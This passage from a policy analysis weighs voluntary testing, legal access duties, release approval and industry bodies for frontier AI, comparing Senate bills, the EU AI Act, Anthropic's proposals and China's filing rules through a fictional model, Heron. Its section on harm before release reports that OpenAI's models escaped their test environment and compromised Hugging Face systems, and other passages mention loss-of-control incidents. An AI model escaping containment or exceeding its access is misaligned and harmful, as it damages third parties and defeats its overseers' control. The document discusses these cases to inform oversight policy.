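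Some delay is more likely when officials want a near-final model, as they reportedly do under the August framework, because by then the developer has finished much of its own testing. The public may wait even longer because trusted partners get access first.

Even a real delay would matter less than the table suggests. Raschka's figures compare public releases, and he notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. A delay postpones sales and the benefits to customers, but an agency that is testing a model already has it. Delays also need not accumulate. If Larch keeps training Heron's successor during the review, the successor can also be 30 days late rather than 60. The imbalance with China might shrink if Beijing adopted a similar process. WIRED reported that the signed order allowed the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, to explore talks on such a process.

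A voluntary 30-day wait delays a developer as much as a compulsory one. Only an approval requirement would make the developer wait longer if officials ran late. Competition with China is therefore a serious argument against an approval requirement, especially one run by a slow agency, but a much weaker argument against a duty to give access.

### What officials are able to do

Rules written by people who do not understand the models could catch harmless ones and miss dangerous ones. During the dispute over the AI executive order, a technology industry source told Axios that it was unclear what "substantive expertise" the Treasury had in finding and fixing models' security vulnerabilities. Kahn (2026) noted in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* that CAISI's experts do not necessarily have the classified information needed to judge some risks, or the advanced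 cyber skills found in parts of the national security establishment.

Dean Ball, a policy analyst who had served in the Trump administration, asked what the intelligence agencies could do in 30 days to make a model safer. He suspected that officials had classified the benchmarking process to hide their failure to agree on a better threshold than the amount of computing used in training. The Congressional Research Service pointed out that the order relies on existing funds and leaves unclear which organisations should do technical work, such as building the benchmark, or what resources they will have.

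These are also reasons to doubt voluntary testing. Poor testers reach wrong conclusions whether or not the law requires the developer to give them access, and the voluntary framework needs a threshold just as a mandate would. Compulsion matters more for the consequences of a mistake. If testers wrongly conclude that Heron is dangerous, Larch can explain the error and release the model anyway. Under an approval requirement, Larch would have to wait until the testers changed their minds.

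Officials can also become more skilled. Samuel Hammond, a colleague of Ball's who welcomed the order, would rather build on CAISI's existing expertise and have the NSA add a confidential test. Testers learn by examining models, so a government that waits for expertise before securing access to them may wait a long time.

### Why a developer would join without being forced

Supporters of voluntary cooperation also have to explain why companies would take part. One reason is that officials may know which foreign groups are trying to steal a developer's weights, which the developer cannot easily find out itself. The Congressional Research Service expects that participants could work more closely on security with defence and civilian agencies.

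Government contracts also give developers a reason to cooperate. *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*, a guide from the law firm Fenwick, points out that the federal government is a significant customer for many developers. Jessica Tillipman, a specialist in government contracts law, said that companies will need to participate if they want federal business. Some critics regard that incentive as a form of compulsion.

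Developers may also hope to gain public trust. According to Kahn, a Future of Life Institute poll of Republican voters found that 79 per cent favoured government testing of AI models before release. The institute campaigns for regulation, so its figures deserve some caution, but they suggest that a company could benefit from saying that officials had tested its model.

The same poll found that 87 per cent wanted the government to be able to block models that threaten national security. Companies that dislike the idea can try to make it look unnecessary by cooperating. But this incentive depends on a credible threat of regulation. When Trump said in September 2026 that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, he weakened one of the main reasons for a reluctant developer to volunteer.

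So far these incentives have worked on most of the large American developers. Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta all publicly welcomed the signed order, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in The American Spectator's *Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing Voluntary Federal AI Review* that the order "gets the balance right". But welcoming the order is easy and does not commit a company to submit its next model.

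The incentives to cooperate are likely to be weakest for a developer with few federal contracts, little reputation to protect and an urgent need for revenue. The Congressional Research Service foresaw gaps in coverage if a developer declines to take part, the criteria are narrow or the reviews are short. Only the first gap is specific to a voluntary scheme, since a mandate could also have narrow criteria or short reviews.

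Suppose five developers can each build a model as good as Heron at finding flaws in pump software, and four submit theirs. Officials can arrange repairs for the flaws those four models find, which gives some protection against the fifth. But they would not know when the fifth model was coming or what it could do that the others could not, and attackers need only one capable model. Officials could offer the fifth developer better terms or appeal to its sense of responsibility, but under a purely voluntary scheme they could not require it to hand over the model.

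## The case for a legal duty to give governments access

An access duty would deal with the uncooperative fifth developer directly, while still leaving it to decide whether to release its model.

The idea has some support from both parties in the US Senate. Mark Warner, a Democrat, said in a speech that the most advanced systems "deserve a higher standard of security before they are widely deployed" (Office of Senator Warner, *On the Senate Floor, Warner Unveils Comprehensive AI Agenda*, 2026). He compared AI to social media, where in his view Congress waited until the problems were obvious. Josh Hawley, a Republican, also wants mandatory testing before deployment, for national security reasons.

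### What a statute would change

The voluntary arrangements cover only the developers that chose to sign, whereas a statute can define which models it covers. In a letter to Senate leaders published by the policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), more than a dozen organisations, including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen, similarly wrote that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". A statute also has practical limits, because a fine has little effect on a foreign company that has no American assets and posts its weights online.

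A statute would also outlast the people now in charge. A president can revoke an executive order with a signature, and a company's new chief executive can drop a voluntary promise. Senator Brian Schatz, quoted in Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026), asked whether companies heading for "the biggest IPOs in human history" would put restraint ahead of shareholder profit. But a statute still needs officials willing to enforce it. Warner's main bill relies on the director of NIST to report violations and the attorney general to prosecute them, and both work for the president. An administration that disliked the law could decline to enforce it, although the next one could enforce it without going back to Congress.

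Supporters also argue that a duty would stop companies from gaining an advantage by refusing access. A developer that cooperates today spends staff time on testers, risks a leak and may release its model later, while a rival that refuses avoids all of this. A duty would place the same burdens on both, and would let a manager who wants to cooperate tell impatient shareholders that the law requires it. The duty would only work if the penalty for refusing were larger than the gain.

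The fourth argument is that a statute would give both sides published rules. In the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), published by Senator Schiff's office, senators asked the administration for the public process and standards it uses to decide when a model is risky enough to restrict. They argued that clear standards preserve companies' incentives to build trusted American models. The letter was about restrictions, but the same reasoning applies to testing. Smaller developers still have not seen the August framework, whereas anyone can read a statute. A statute may leave the exact threshold classified, but it would at least specify whom a company must deal with, how early, and what happens if the company refuses.

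### Three Senate bills

| | S.5061 (Warner) | Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026 (Warner) | S.2938 (Hawley and Blumenthal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Models that perform well, or could after modification, at tasks posing a serious risk to national security, the economy, or public health or safety | New models from frontier developers | Models trained with more than 10^26 operations |
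| Who gets access | The NSA's AI security centre | A new AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department | The Energy Department |
| When | At least 21 days before the model enters commerce | At least 45 days before release | Before deployment |
| What developers provide | The model, its weights and the software needed to run it | The model, a safety plan and incident reports | Code, training data, weights and design details, on request |
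| Other main powers | A public registry; security guidance that developers may ignore | Enforceable technical standards and security controls | A ban on deployment by developers that do not take part |
| Progress | Introduced 21 July 2026 | Blocked 29 September 2026 | Sent to committee 29 September 2025 |

#### S.5061

Warner's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* defines a frontier model by what it can do. The phrase "could be modified to exhibit" would extend the definition to models whose dangerous skills appear only after someone removes their safeguards or retrains them. The definition would also cover open models, which the August framework leaves out.

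A new Artificial Intelligence Risk Board inside NIST would determine which capabilities count and periodically revise its tests. The Board could update these technical details without a new law, which answers much of the argument that statutes cannot keep up with the models. Five federal officials or agencies would choose members, who would serve alongside outside experts, including some from AI developers.

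The bill would also let operators of critical infrastructure test a new model against systems like their own, in a secure NSA test-bed, before its release. For example, a water company could test what Heron, a model from the fictional developer Larch, does to pumps like its own. The bill's system for reporting AI safety incidents would be voluntary, and Senator Warner's office says in *Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda* (2026) that it follows the aviation industry's. Making only this part voluntary seems sensible, because officials can verify that they have received a model but cannot easily verify that a company has reported every embarrassing accident.

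Some of the drafting needs work. The heading of the access clause refers to "public release", but in the text the 21 days run back from the date the model enters "interstate or foreign commerce". If Larch sells Heron to hospitals on 1 September and to the public on 1 October, the NSA should receive it by 10 September under the heading and by 11 August under the text. The bill also tells the NSA to use resources provided under Executive Order 14110, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* lists no cosponsors.

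#### The 45-day bill and Senator Cruz's objection

Warner's second bill is stronger. It would give the new board 45 days with each model and require developers to report safety and security incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if there is an imminent threat to national security. The board could also set enforceable standards, so the bill goes beyond a duty to give access.

On 29 September 2026, the day Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord, Warner asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent. That procedure fails if a single senator objects, and Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Commerce Committee, did. Roll Call reported several reasons:

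- The bill would give the board and the Commerce Department too much authority. Cruz would prefer a role for "independent judges".
- Federal standards should also deal with the growing patchwork of state laws.
- AI development is an economic and ideological race with China.
- Congress should not legislate hastily or without involving both parties.

The complaint about authority is reasonable for a board that can write binding standards, but it is weaker against the access requirement. A judge could settle disputes about whether a model is covered without weakening the duty. The demand to override state laws is a separate bargain that Congress could attach to almost any AI bill. Competition with China is a strong objection only if developers would have to wait for officials before starting their own tests.

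Cruz had a fair point about haste, since the bill did not yet have a number when Warner asked the Senate to pass it. Cruz said he was working on a separate bill on catastrophic AI risks with the Republican leader, John Thune, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Warner promised to keep pressing for his own bill (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*).

#### S.2938

Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal would have the Energy Department test AI models. According to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, the department would run standardised and classified tests, try at least as hard as real attackers to break models' safeguards, and report its findings to developers. It would also send Congress a yearly plan covering options such as licensing. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

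To avoid the bill's ban on deployment, a developer would have to take part in the tests but would not have to pass them. The bill could still work like an approval requirement in practice. Developers must supply whatever material the department requests, so officials could perhaps delay a release by continuing to ask for more.

S.2938 applies to companies that start a training run above the threshold, so officials could learn about a model while the developer is still building it or using it only internally. This is an advantage over a duty that begins shortly before release. S.5061 does not cover models that never enter commerce. That is a serious omission, because developers use unreleased models in their own work, and the ARI letter complained that companies had not been fully open about loss-of-control incidents involving such models.

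The weakness of S.2938 is its threshold of 10^26 training operations. Computing power is easy to measure, but a developer with a more efficient training method could use fewer operations to build an equally dangerous model, which the bill would not cover.

The bill has two cosponsors, one from each party, but its last recorded action was referral to the committee that Cruz chairs. In September 2026, Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI legislation, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). Senate negotiators have also discussed a power to block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

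### What refusal would cost

S.5061 sets a fine of at least $100,000 a day and S.2938 one of at least $1 million. Both figures are minimums.

Fortune reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter. That is about $185 million a day, so the smaller fine would be about 0.05 per cent of daily revenue and the larger about 0.5 per cent. At that quarterly rate, annual revenue would be $68 billion, and the EU's maximum fine of 3 per cent of turnover would be about $2 billion.

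| | S.5061 | S.2938 |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum fine per day | $100,000 | $1 million |
| Share of Anthropic's daily revenue | 0.05% | 0.5% |
| Minimum fine for a full year | $36.5 million | $365 million |
| Time for minimum fines to reach $2 billion | About 55 years | About 5.5 years |
| Share of daily revenue for a developer earning $20 million a year | About 180% | About 1,800% |

The comparison with Europe is imperfect because the EU's figure is a maximum, and the Commission could impose much less. Still, a penalty set as a percentage of revenue would treat developers more evenly than a flat daily minimum, which hardly affects a large developer and could ruin a small one.

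If giving officials access would delay Heron by 21 days, and Heron would earn Larch $2 million a day, Larch would gain $42 million in sales by refusing. S.5061's minimum fine would take 420 days to cancel that gain, and S.2938's would take 42 days. A court could presumably impose more than the minimum, but S.5061 gives no guidance on when it should.

S.5061 fines a developer for each day its model is on the market without the NSA's security guidance. A developer that gives access late therefore keeps paying until the NSA issues that guidance, and the bill sets no deadline for the agency to do so.

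On the other hand, the attorney general must give a developer seven days' notice before starting a case. The developer can comply in that time by withdrawing the model and giving the NSA access. On a plain reading, Larch could release Heron without telling anyone, sell it until a week after the notice arrived, and pay nothing.

Withdrawal would probably worry Larch more than the fine, though. Hospitals that had built Heron into their systems would lose it suddenly, and some might not use it again. A developer that had released its model's weights would be worse off, since it could not withdraw them and might have no way to comply.

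### The European duty

Under the EU's access duty, in force since 2025 and enforceable since August 2026, the AI Office decides when to ask for access to a model, and developers do not have to hand over each new one on a set date. To help the office know where to look, the AI Act requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has used, or will use, more than 10^25 operations in training, a tenth of the threshold in S.2938.

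The AI Office would normally begin by requesting documents. Article 91 of the Act lets the Commission demand technical documentation and any other information it needs to check compliance. A developer that ignores such a demand or refuses access to its model risks a fine. Before using its Article 92 power to evaluate a model, the office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer about internal tests and safeguards. It can then do the evaluation itself or appoint independent experts to do it.

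The Code of Practice makes this process more predictable. It gives developers a recognised way to show that they meet the Act's obligations. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to send the AI Office a safety report on each model with systemic risk, normally before release. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined in 2025. It still has the same duties under the Act and must show in some other way that it complies.

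A power to ask for access spares harmless models from review and suits an office with limited staff. Its main drawback is that the office may not examine a dangerous model until after the public has it. The American bills would guarantee officials early access, but could leave them with more models than they can test well. The Commission has had its enforcement powers for only four months, so it is too early to say how well the European approach works.

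### Laws that require reports but not models

The United States has already compelled frontier developers to share information. In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents wide powers over industry for national defence. Companies training models with more than 10^26 operations had to report their training plans, how they protected their weights, and the results of their safety tests to the government, but they did not have to provide the models.

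Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, less than 15 months after Biden signed it. The duty had been binding, but it was as easy to end as a voluntary framework. Supporters who want an access duty to survive a change of government therefore need a statute.

California, New York and Illinois have since passed their own laws requiring frontier developers to be more open about their models, adopt safety frameworks and report incidents, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. When California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025, the sponsors of New York's bill, Gounardes and Bores (2025), wrote in *California Shows Commonsense AI Safeguards are Possible* that the law showed such safeguards were necessary and possible. The FRONTIER Act, proposed in the House, would create similar federal reporting duties, according to *Frontier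 Act Section by Section* (2026) from Representative Trahan's office.

Reports are cheaper than access and carry little risk of theft. They can also cover what testing before release would miss, such as accidents after release or, under the FRONTIER Act, catastrophic risks from a developer's internal use of its models. But a report normally contains only what the developer looked for and found. If Larch never tested Heron on pump software, an honest report would leave out the danger. State officials also lack the NSA's secret knowledge of threats, so they would find it harder to notice what was missing. Reports and access therefore work better together than alone.

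### If the tests are unfinished

S.5061 would let a developer release its model after 21 days even if the NSA had barely started testing. The law firm King & Spalding noted in *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026) that the bill also provides no way to settle disagreements over test results and does not explain how companies would take part in a classified review.

Twenty-one calendar days is about 15 working days, which is fewer than the 20 working days in the EU's Code of Practice and usually too few for testers to design new tests. The NSA might therefore be least prepared for a model with a new kind of dangerous skill. The 45-day bill allows about 32 working days, which seems much more realistic.

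Tests unfinished at release would still have some value. S.5061 does not require the NSA to return the model on release day, so the agency could keep testing. If it found a danger in October, Larch could tighten Heron's filters. Late findings are much less useful for open models, because people may already have downloaded copies without those filters.

Congress could let officials who have found a specific danger extend the period, but every extension would delay release and so amount to a temporary veto. Starting the tests earlier would be simpler. Developers could give testers an unfinished version and then the near-final one, on which testers would repeat only the most important tests. Few of these details need to be in the statute, but someone must have the authority to set them.

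### The danger of moving weights

The handover of weights is probably the weakest part of S.5061. The bill requires access to the weights and all the software needed to run the model. It does not explicitly require a copy to leave the developer's premises, so the NSA could perhaps examine the model there. But King & Spalding advises developers to prepare for "secure transfer of sensitive model assets", and a test-bed at the NSA would be hard to run without copies.

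Each copy gives thieves another target, and a central store would hold several companies' models in one place. Suppose, with invented figures, that each of five developers has a 2 per cent chance of having its model stolen in a given year, and that a government store holding all five has a 1 per cent chance of being robbed of them all. The expected number of stolen models would rise from 0.10 a year to about 0.15. The chance of all five being stolen in the same year would rise from about three in a billion, if thefts from the developers are independent, to about 1 per cent. The NSA may be able to keep the risk to its store below 1 per cent, but the store would be an extremely attractive target.

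Testers could get most of the benefits of holding the weights by working on secure equipment at the developer's premises, with logging switched off. A better law would make this the default and allow a transfer of the weights only when testers can explain why they need one.

It would also limit what officials may do with the model. Executive Order 14409 provides for limits on use and disclosure, but the section of S.5061 that creates the access duty does not restrict the NSA's own use of a model or set a date for deleting it. As an intelligence agency, the NSA could have its own uses for a model that is very good at breaking into computers. A developer might accept compulsory testing and still object strongly to supplying a hacking tool under threat of a fine. Congress could remove much of that objection by allowing the NSA to use the model only for testing and defence, unless the developer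 agrees otherwise.

### Whether access achieves anything without power over release

Under S.5061, the NSA would share security guidance that developers could ignore. The organisations behind the ARI letter want much more, including government safety standards and mandatory independent audits. Learning that a model is dangerous may be of little use to officials if they cannot stop its release.

The answer depends largely on who can fix the problem. When Heron finds a flaw in pump software, the manufacturer can repair it and water companies can install the repair, all without Larch's permission. Early access can therefore prevent a good deal of harm from software flaws even if the AI developer does nothing.

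Access would also help officials use powers they already have, such as the export controls they applied to two Anthropic models in June 2026. Officials who have tested a model can target such measures more accurately and see when the measures are unnecessary. And a company that released a model after a specific official warning would find it hard to claim later that nobody could have foreseen the harm.

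Biological dangers are harder to deal with in this way. If testers found that Heron could guide a novice through making a dangerous virus, no manufacturer could quickly fix people's vulnerability to it. Health agencies could prepare tests and treatments, but that usually takes much longer than 21 or even 45 days. Larch would control the effective remedies, such as stronger filters or a delayed release, and an access duty would leave it free to reject them.

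## The case for government approval before release

People who favour government approval think a public authority should decide whether Larch may release a model as dangerous as Heron. Their most prominent ally is Dario Amodei, the head of the frontier developer Anthropic, who proposed in June 2026 that the government should be able to block or reverse the release of dangerous models. However, under a plan that Anthropic's competitor OpenAI had published eight days earlier, evaluators could not block a release (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026).

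### Who gains and who pays

A developer earns the profits from a release but would pay only part of the cost of a disaster. Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer called Larch could make its model Heron safer by spending another month on its filters. The delay would cost Larch $60 million in sales and its customers $20 million in benefits. Releasing Heron now would add a 1 per cent chance of a $10 billion disaster, an expected harm of $100 million. That is more than the $80 million total cost of the delay, so Larch should wait if everyone's interests are counted. But if Larch is worth $1 billion, victims could recover no more than that. Its own expected loss from a disaster is then only $10 million, less than the $60 million it would lose by waiting, so it does better by releasing now.

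The threat of lawsuits may not be enough for the same reason. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that liability is necessary but cannot ensure safety on its own.

Companies sometimes choose to delay their models. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect its weights and improve the model's alignment with its developers' intentions. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A developer with less money or a closer competitor might not accept such a delay.

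Some harms are also permanent. Larch could not recall published weights, and even if it withdrew a closed model, it could not undo the creation of a virus that someone had already made with the model's help. Officials can end a mistaken delay as soon as they change their minds. This difference is a good reason to check for catastrophic dangers before release, but a much weaker reason to check for ordinary faults that a developer can fix afterwards.

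If officials can only advise, Larch can weigh their warning against $60 million in lost sales and release Heron anyway. Opponents of a veto can answer that officials already have export controls. Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026) describes how the Commerce Department used them against Anthropic shortly after Amodei's June essay. But that episode also supports having a statute, which could add published criteria and a route of appeal to a power that was improvised.

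### Amodei's aviation model

Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares frontier models to cars, aeroplanes and drugs, and bases his proposal for regulating them on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft. He had previously argued mainly for transparency laws, because he feared that rules written too early would create pointless work and miss the real dangers. The hacking ability of Anthropic's own Mythos persuaded him that the dangers were now clear enough for binding rules.

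The evaluators could be a government agency or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. They would test for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. A framework Anthropic (2026) published with the essay would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research.

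The framework sets no pass mark, but an agency could act if a model posed "a significant risk of catastrophic harm" despite its safeguards. It could also act if the developer skipped an evaluation, chose a biased or unqualified evaluator, or gave the evaluator too little time or access. Those procedural failures are much easier to prove than the risk itself. The agency could fine the developer, ban it from releasing further models until it corrects the fault and, in extreme cases, restrict models already in use.

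Anthropic's framework is looser than aircraft certification. An airline cannot carry passengers in a new type of aircraft until the FAA certifies it. Under the framework, an outside evaluator reviews a risk report that the developer publishes at least every six months. This appears to let a developer release a model with its own summary of the tests and receive the evaluator's review months later.

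The framework also offers legislators optional safeguards against abuse. One would bar the agency from acting on its own assessment of risk. The agency then could not veto Heron if an evaluator had passed it, even if officials knew from secret intelligence that a terrorist group needed exactly the help Heron could give.

### The Senate draft of September 2026

Congress has come closest to creating such a power this year with the bill on catastrophic risks that Senators Cruz, Thune and Klobuchar tried to write. Stan, drawing on reporting by Reuters, wrote that the draft would let the government block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and that developers could challenge the decision in federal court. Developers would also have a "duty of care" to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The commerce secretary could ask for proof that they were taking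 reasonable steps, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026).

*Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 10 September that senators might introduce the bill within a week. A day later, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) described renewed disputes over how far the bill should go, and concerns from Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee. The negotiators had not settled how much power the government would have or who would run the tests. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts. The draft would also have overridden state AI laws, a major concession for senators who value those laws when the federal power replacing them is undefined.

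By the end of the month the talks had stalled. Cruz said there was no bipartisan agreement and that the committee could not take up the bill until after the November election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Lawmakers are now discussing what the next Congress will do about AI, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026). Bills that have not passed when it convenes in January will lapse, so the senators would have to start again. The record in the states is not encouraging for them. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that the strictest state bills had made little progress by June 2026, while modest ones close to existing industry practice became law.

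### How hard it should be to block a model

In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, and it was narrower than the June framework. Under the draft, only the Commerce Department could suspend a model. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the department would have to persuade a federal court that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

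Imminent harm is difficult to show before a model's release, because the harm depends on what future users do. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, adds that the court would have to consider how a blocking order would harm the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm of not blocking the model. Anthropic promised to revise the part of the draft that overrides state laws. Six weeks later, Amodei called for a broader power that would also cover models a developer trains or uses internally.

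The FRONTIER Act, a House bill, would also let a state or federal attorney general ask a judge to block a model if a licensed private verifier found it too dangerous to release, according to the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*.

| Proposal (2026) | Who could stop a model | Grounds | What they could stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's framework, June | An agency, perhaps only through a court | Significant risk of catastrophic harm, or a missing or poor evaluation | Further releases; in extreme cases, use of released models |
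| FRONTIER Act, July | A court, at an attorney general's request | A verifier's finding that the model is too dangerous | Deployment |
| Senate draft, September | The government, subject to challenge in court | The government judges the model unsafe | Release |
| Anthropic's leaked bill, October | A court, at the Commerce Department's request | Foreseeable and imminent risk above the set thresholds | Release or use |
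| Amodei's principles, November | The government, through a defined administrative process | Unacceptable risk to the public | Release, internal use and training |

None of these is clearly an approval requirement, because a developer could apparently release a model unless someone intervened. They would delay fewer harmless models than a rule requiring permission for every release, but they depend on officials noticing a danger and acting quickly. S.2938 comes closer to an approval requirement because it makes participation in government tests a condition of release.

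### Mistaken vetoes

No agreed test separates safe models from unsafe ones. Anthropic's framework says that a mature system of independent evaluation does not yet exist. The Washington Examiner article, which supports the FRONTIER Act, says the tests for catastrophic risks "don't exist yet".

Even a fairly good test could block more safe models than dangerous ones. Suppose that 5 models in every 100 are dangerous, and that a test catches 90 per cent of those but fails 10 per cent of safe models. On average, it would block 4.5 dangerous models and 9.5 safe ones, so about two-thirds of the blocked models would be harmless. Using the earlier invented figures, delaying a safe model by a month would cost $80 million, or $760 million in total. That could be worth paying to prevent a $10 billion disaster, but not to prevent minor harms. Officials could reduce the cost by retesting every failed model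 more carefully.

Some of the wrongly blocked models would be useful for defence, but officials could let trusted partners use a blocked model.

The critics are right that officials would have to make disputed judgements. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) considers such disputes unavoidable given the present state of risk assessment, but he still prefers a government veto to trusting companies to weigh the public's interests against their own. His argument is persuasive for extreme dangers, where someone has to make the judgement anyway, but it would not justify a veto over every risk.

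### Incumbents, favouritism and free speech

David Sacks has mocked Amodei's idea as a "DMV for AI", referring to the state offices that license American drivers. Kahn (2026) replied that many industries thrive despite safety regulation. The number of skilled testers the government could hire would largely determine which comparison proves right.

Another suspicion is that Anthropic wants rules that only rich companies can afford to follow. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that the June proposals would draw this accusation. The revenue and spending thresholds partly answer it, since they would exempt most start-ups. But, like the computing threshold in S.2938, they could miss a dangerous model that was cheap to train. Anthropic says in its framework that a threshold based on capabilities may eventually make sense.

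A veto would also give officials a powerful way to reward friends and punish critics. Anthropic's framework would require the agency to hold equally capable models to the same standards, and would let developers challenge its decisions quickly in court. Requiring the agency to win a lawsuit before it can stop a model would protect better against such abuse, but officials may not have time to wait for a ruling. The framework's best compromise is a temporary block that lapses unless a court upholds it within a set period.

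In the United States, a veto could also conflict with the First Amendment. American courts are very suspicious of "prior restraint", meaning an order that forbids publication in advance. In 1999 a federal appeals panel held that licensing rules for exporting encryption source code were an unconstitutional prior restraint, but the court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case. Courts have not settled whether model weights count as speech. A ban on publishing them would probably be harder to defend than limits on a service that a company runs on its own computers.

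A quick court hearing would also help. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court required censors to go promptly to a judge and carry the burden of proof. A temporary block with a short deadline would fit that precedent better than an agency's secret, indefinite refusal.

### China's filing regime

China already requires something close to approval. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company must complete a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator, before it offers the public an AI service that could influence opinion or mobilise people. This is legally a filing rather than a licence, but in practice a company cannot launch a public chatbot until officials accept the filing.

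The company submits its user agreement, its rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords, a set of test questions and a report on its own security assessment. Provincial officials review the material and may test the service before the national regulator decides. By the end of March 2025, 346 services had completed the process, and more have done so since.

The checks mostly concern content. A technical standard issued in February 2024 lists 31 risks, beginning with content that violates "core socialist values" and including discrimination, commercial violations and infringement of people's rights. The company must have at least 2,000 test questions, and in a sample of 1,000, at least 90 per cent of the answers must be acceptable. The service must also refuse at least 95 per cent of a set of forbidden questions, and no more than 5 per cent of a set it should answer.

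China's review system shows that a government can review hundreds of AI services before release without stopping its industry from producing strong models, but it provides little evidence about catastrophic risk. A chatbot that gives a politically unacceptable answer to one question in ten may embarrass its developer, but a model that gives working instructions for making a virus one time in ten would be a disaster. The Chinese tests also do not establish whether a model can break into a water company's network, and the rules do not apply to models that a company uses only internally.

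### Harm before release

LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* recounts that in July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped their test environment during an internal evaluation and compromised part of the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Requiring approval before release would not have prevented this.

Requiring approval before release could even increase the risk from internal use. If officials delayed Heron's release, Larch might keep using the model to write code and design its successor. Larch would lose sales, but its research would speed up, and a model too dangerous for the public could be in use inside the company for months with little outside supervision.

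Amodei's November principles would therefore let the government block internal training and use. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) similarly proposes letting officials go to court to halt development or internal deployment. A release has a date, but developers often start using a model while they are still training it, so it is harder to decide when internal use should require approval. Banning all unapproved internal use would also forbid the tests on which approval depends, since developers cannot test a model without running it. Regulators could instead allow testing on isolated computers and require approval before a developer connected the model to the internet or used it in research.

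Amodei also proposes a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a developer may use a much more capable model to improve future ones. Anthropic has promised to try 14 days. Lifland, whose AI Futures Project forecasts AI progress, estimates that the longer period would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and that the 14-day period would delay it by about two weeks if Anthropic maintained it throughout. Both estimates are very uncertain, but they suggest that a waiting period would add a modest amount of time for testing.

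Either rule would be harder to enforce than a ban on release. Anyone can see whether Heron is on sale, but officials would need access to Larch's records, or people inside the company, to learn that its researchers had started using the model early.

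## The case for a supervised industry body or independent auditors

Governments may struggle to hire enough good testers, whether the law lets them block a model or only gives them access to it. Two kinds of proposal would therefore move most of the checking to private organisations. One is a single body, supervised by a public regulator, that all frontier developers must join and obey. The other is a market of independent auditors, in which each developer hires its own.

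### How FINRA works

The usual model for the industry body is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that oversees American stockbrokers. *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026) explains that a brokerage firm has to join FINRA before it can trade securities. More than 3,000 firms belong. Industry fees fund its $1.3 billion budget, which is almost as large as that of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that supervises it.

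FINRA writes its own rules on matters such as fraud, record-keeping and the supervision of staff. A minor change takes effect as soon as FINRA publishes it, and the SEC then has 60 days to reverse it. A major rewrite needs public comment and approval first, which often takes a few months. FINRA also inspects firms, investigates suspected violations, and can impose fines, suspensions or permanent bans. A firm that objects can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC, and then to a federal court.

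This supervision distinguishes FINRA from a trade association. The Frontier Model Forum, through which several AI developers already coordinate on risk, has no compulsory membership, no legal authority and no agency reviewing its work.

### Hassabis's two phases

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a similar "Standards Body" for frontier models in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* on 14 July 2026. In the first phase, developers would voluntarily submit models up to 30 days before release. The body would work with federal agencies and national laboratories to test for dangerous cyber and biological skills and for signs of deception. Once the tests had proved "effective and robust", a second phase would require frontier models to pass them before deployment in the United States.

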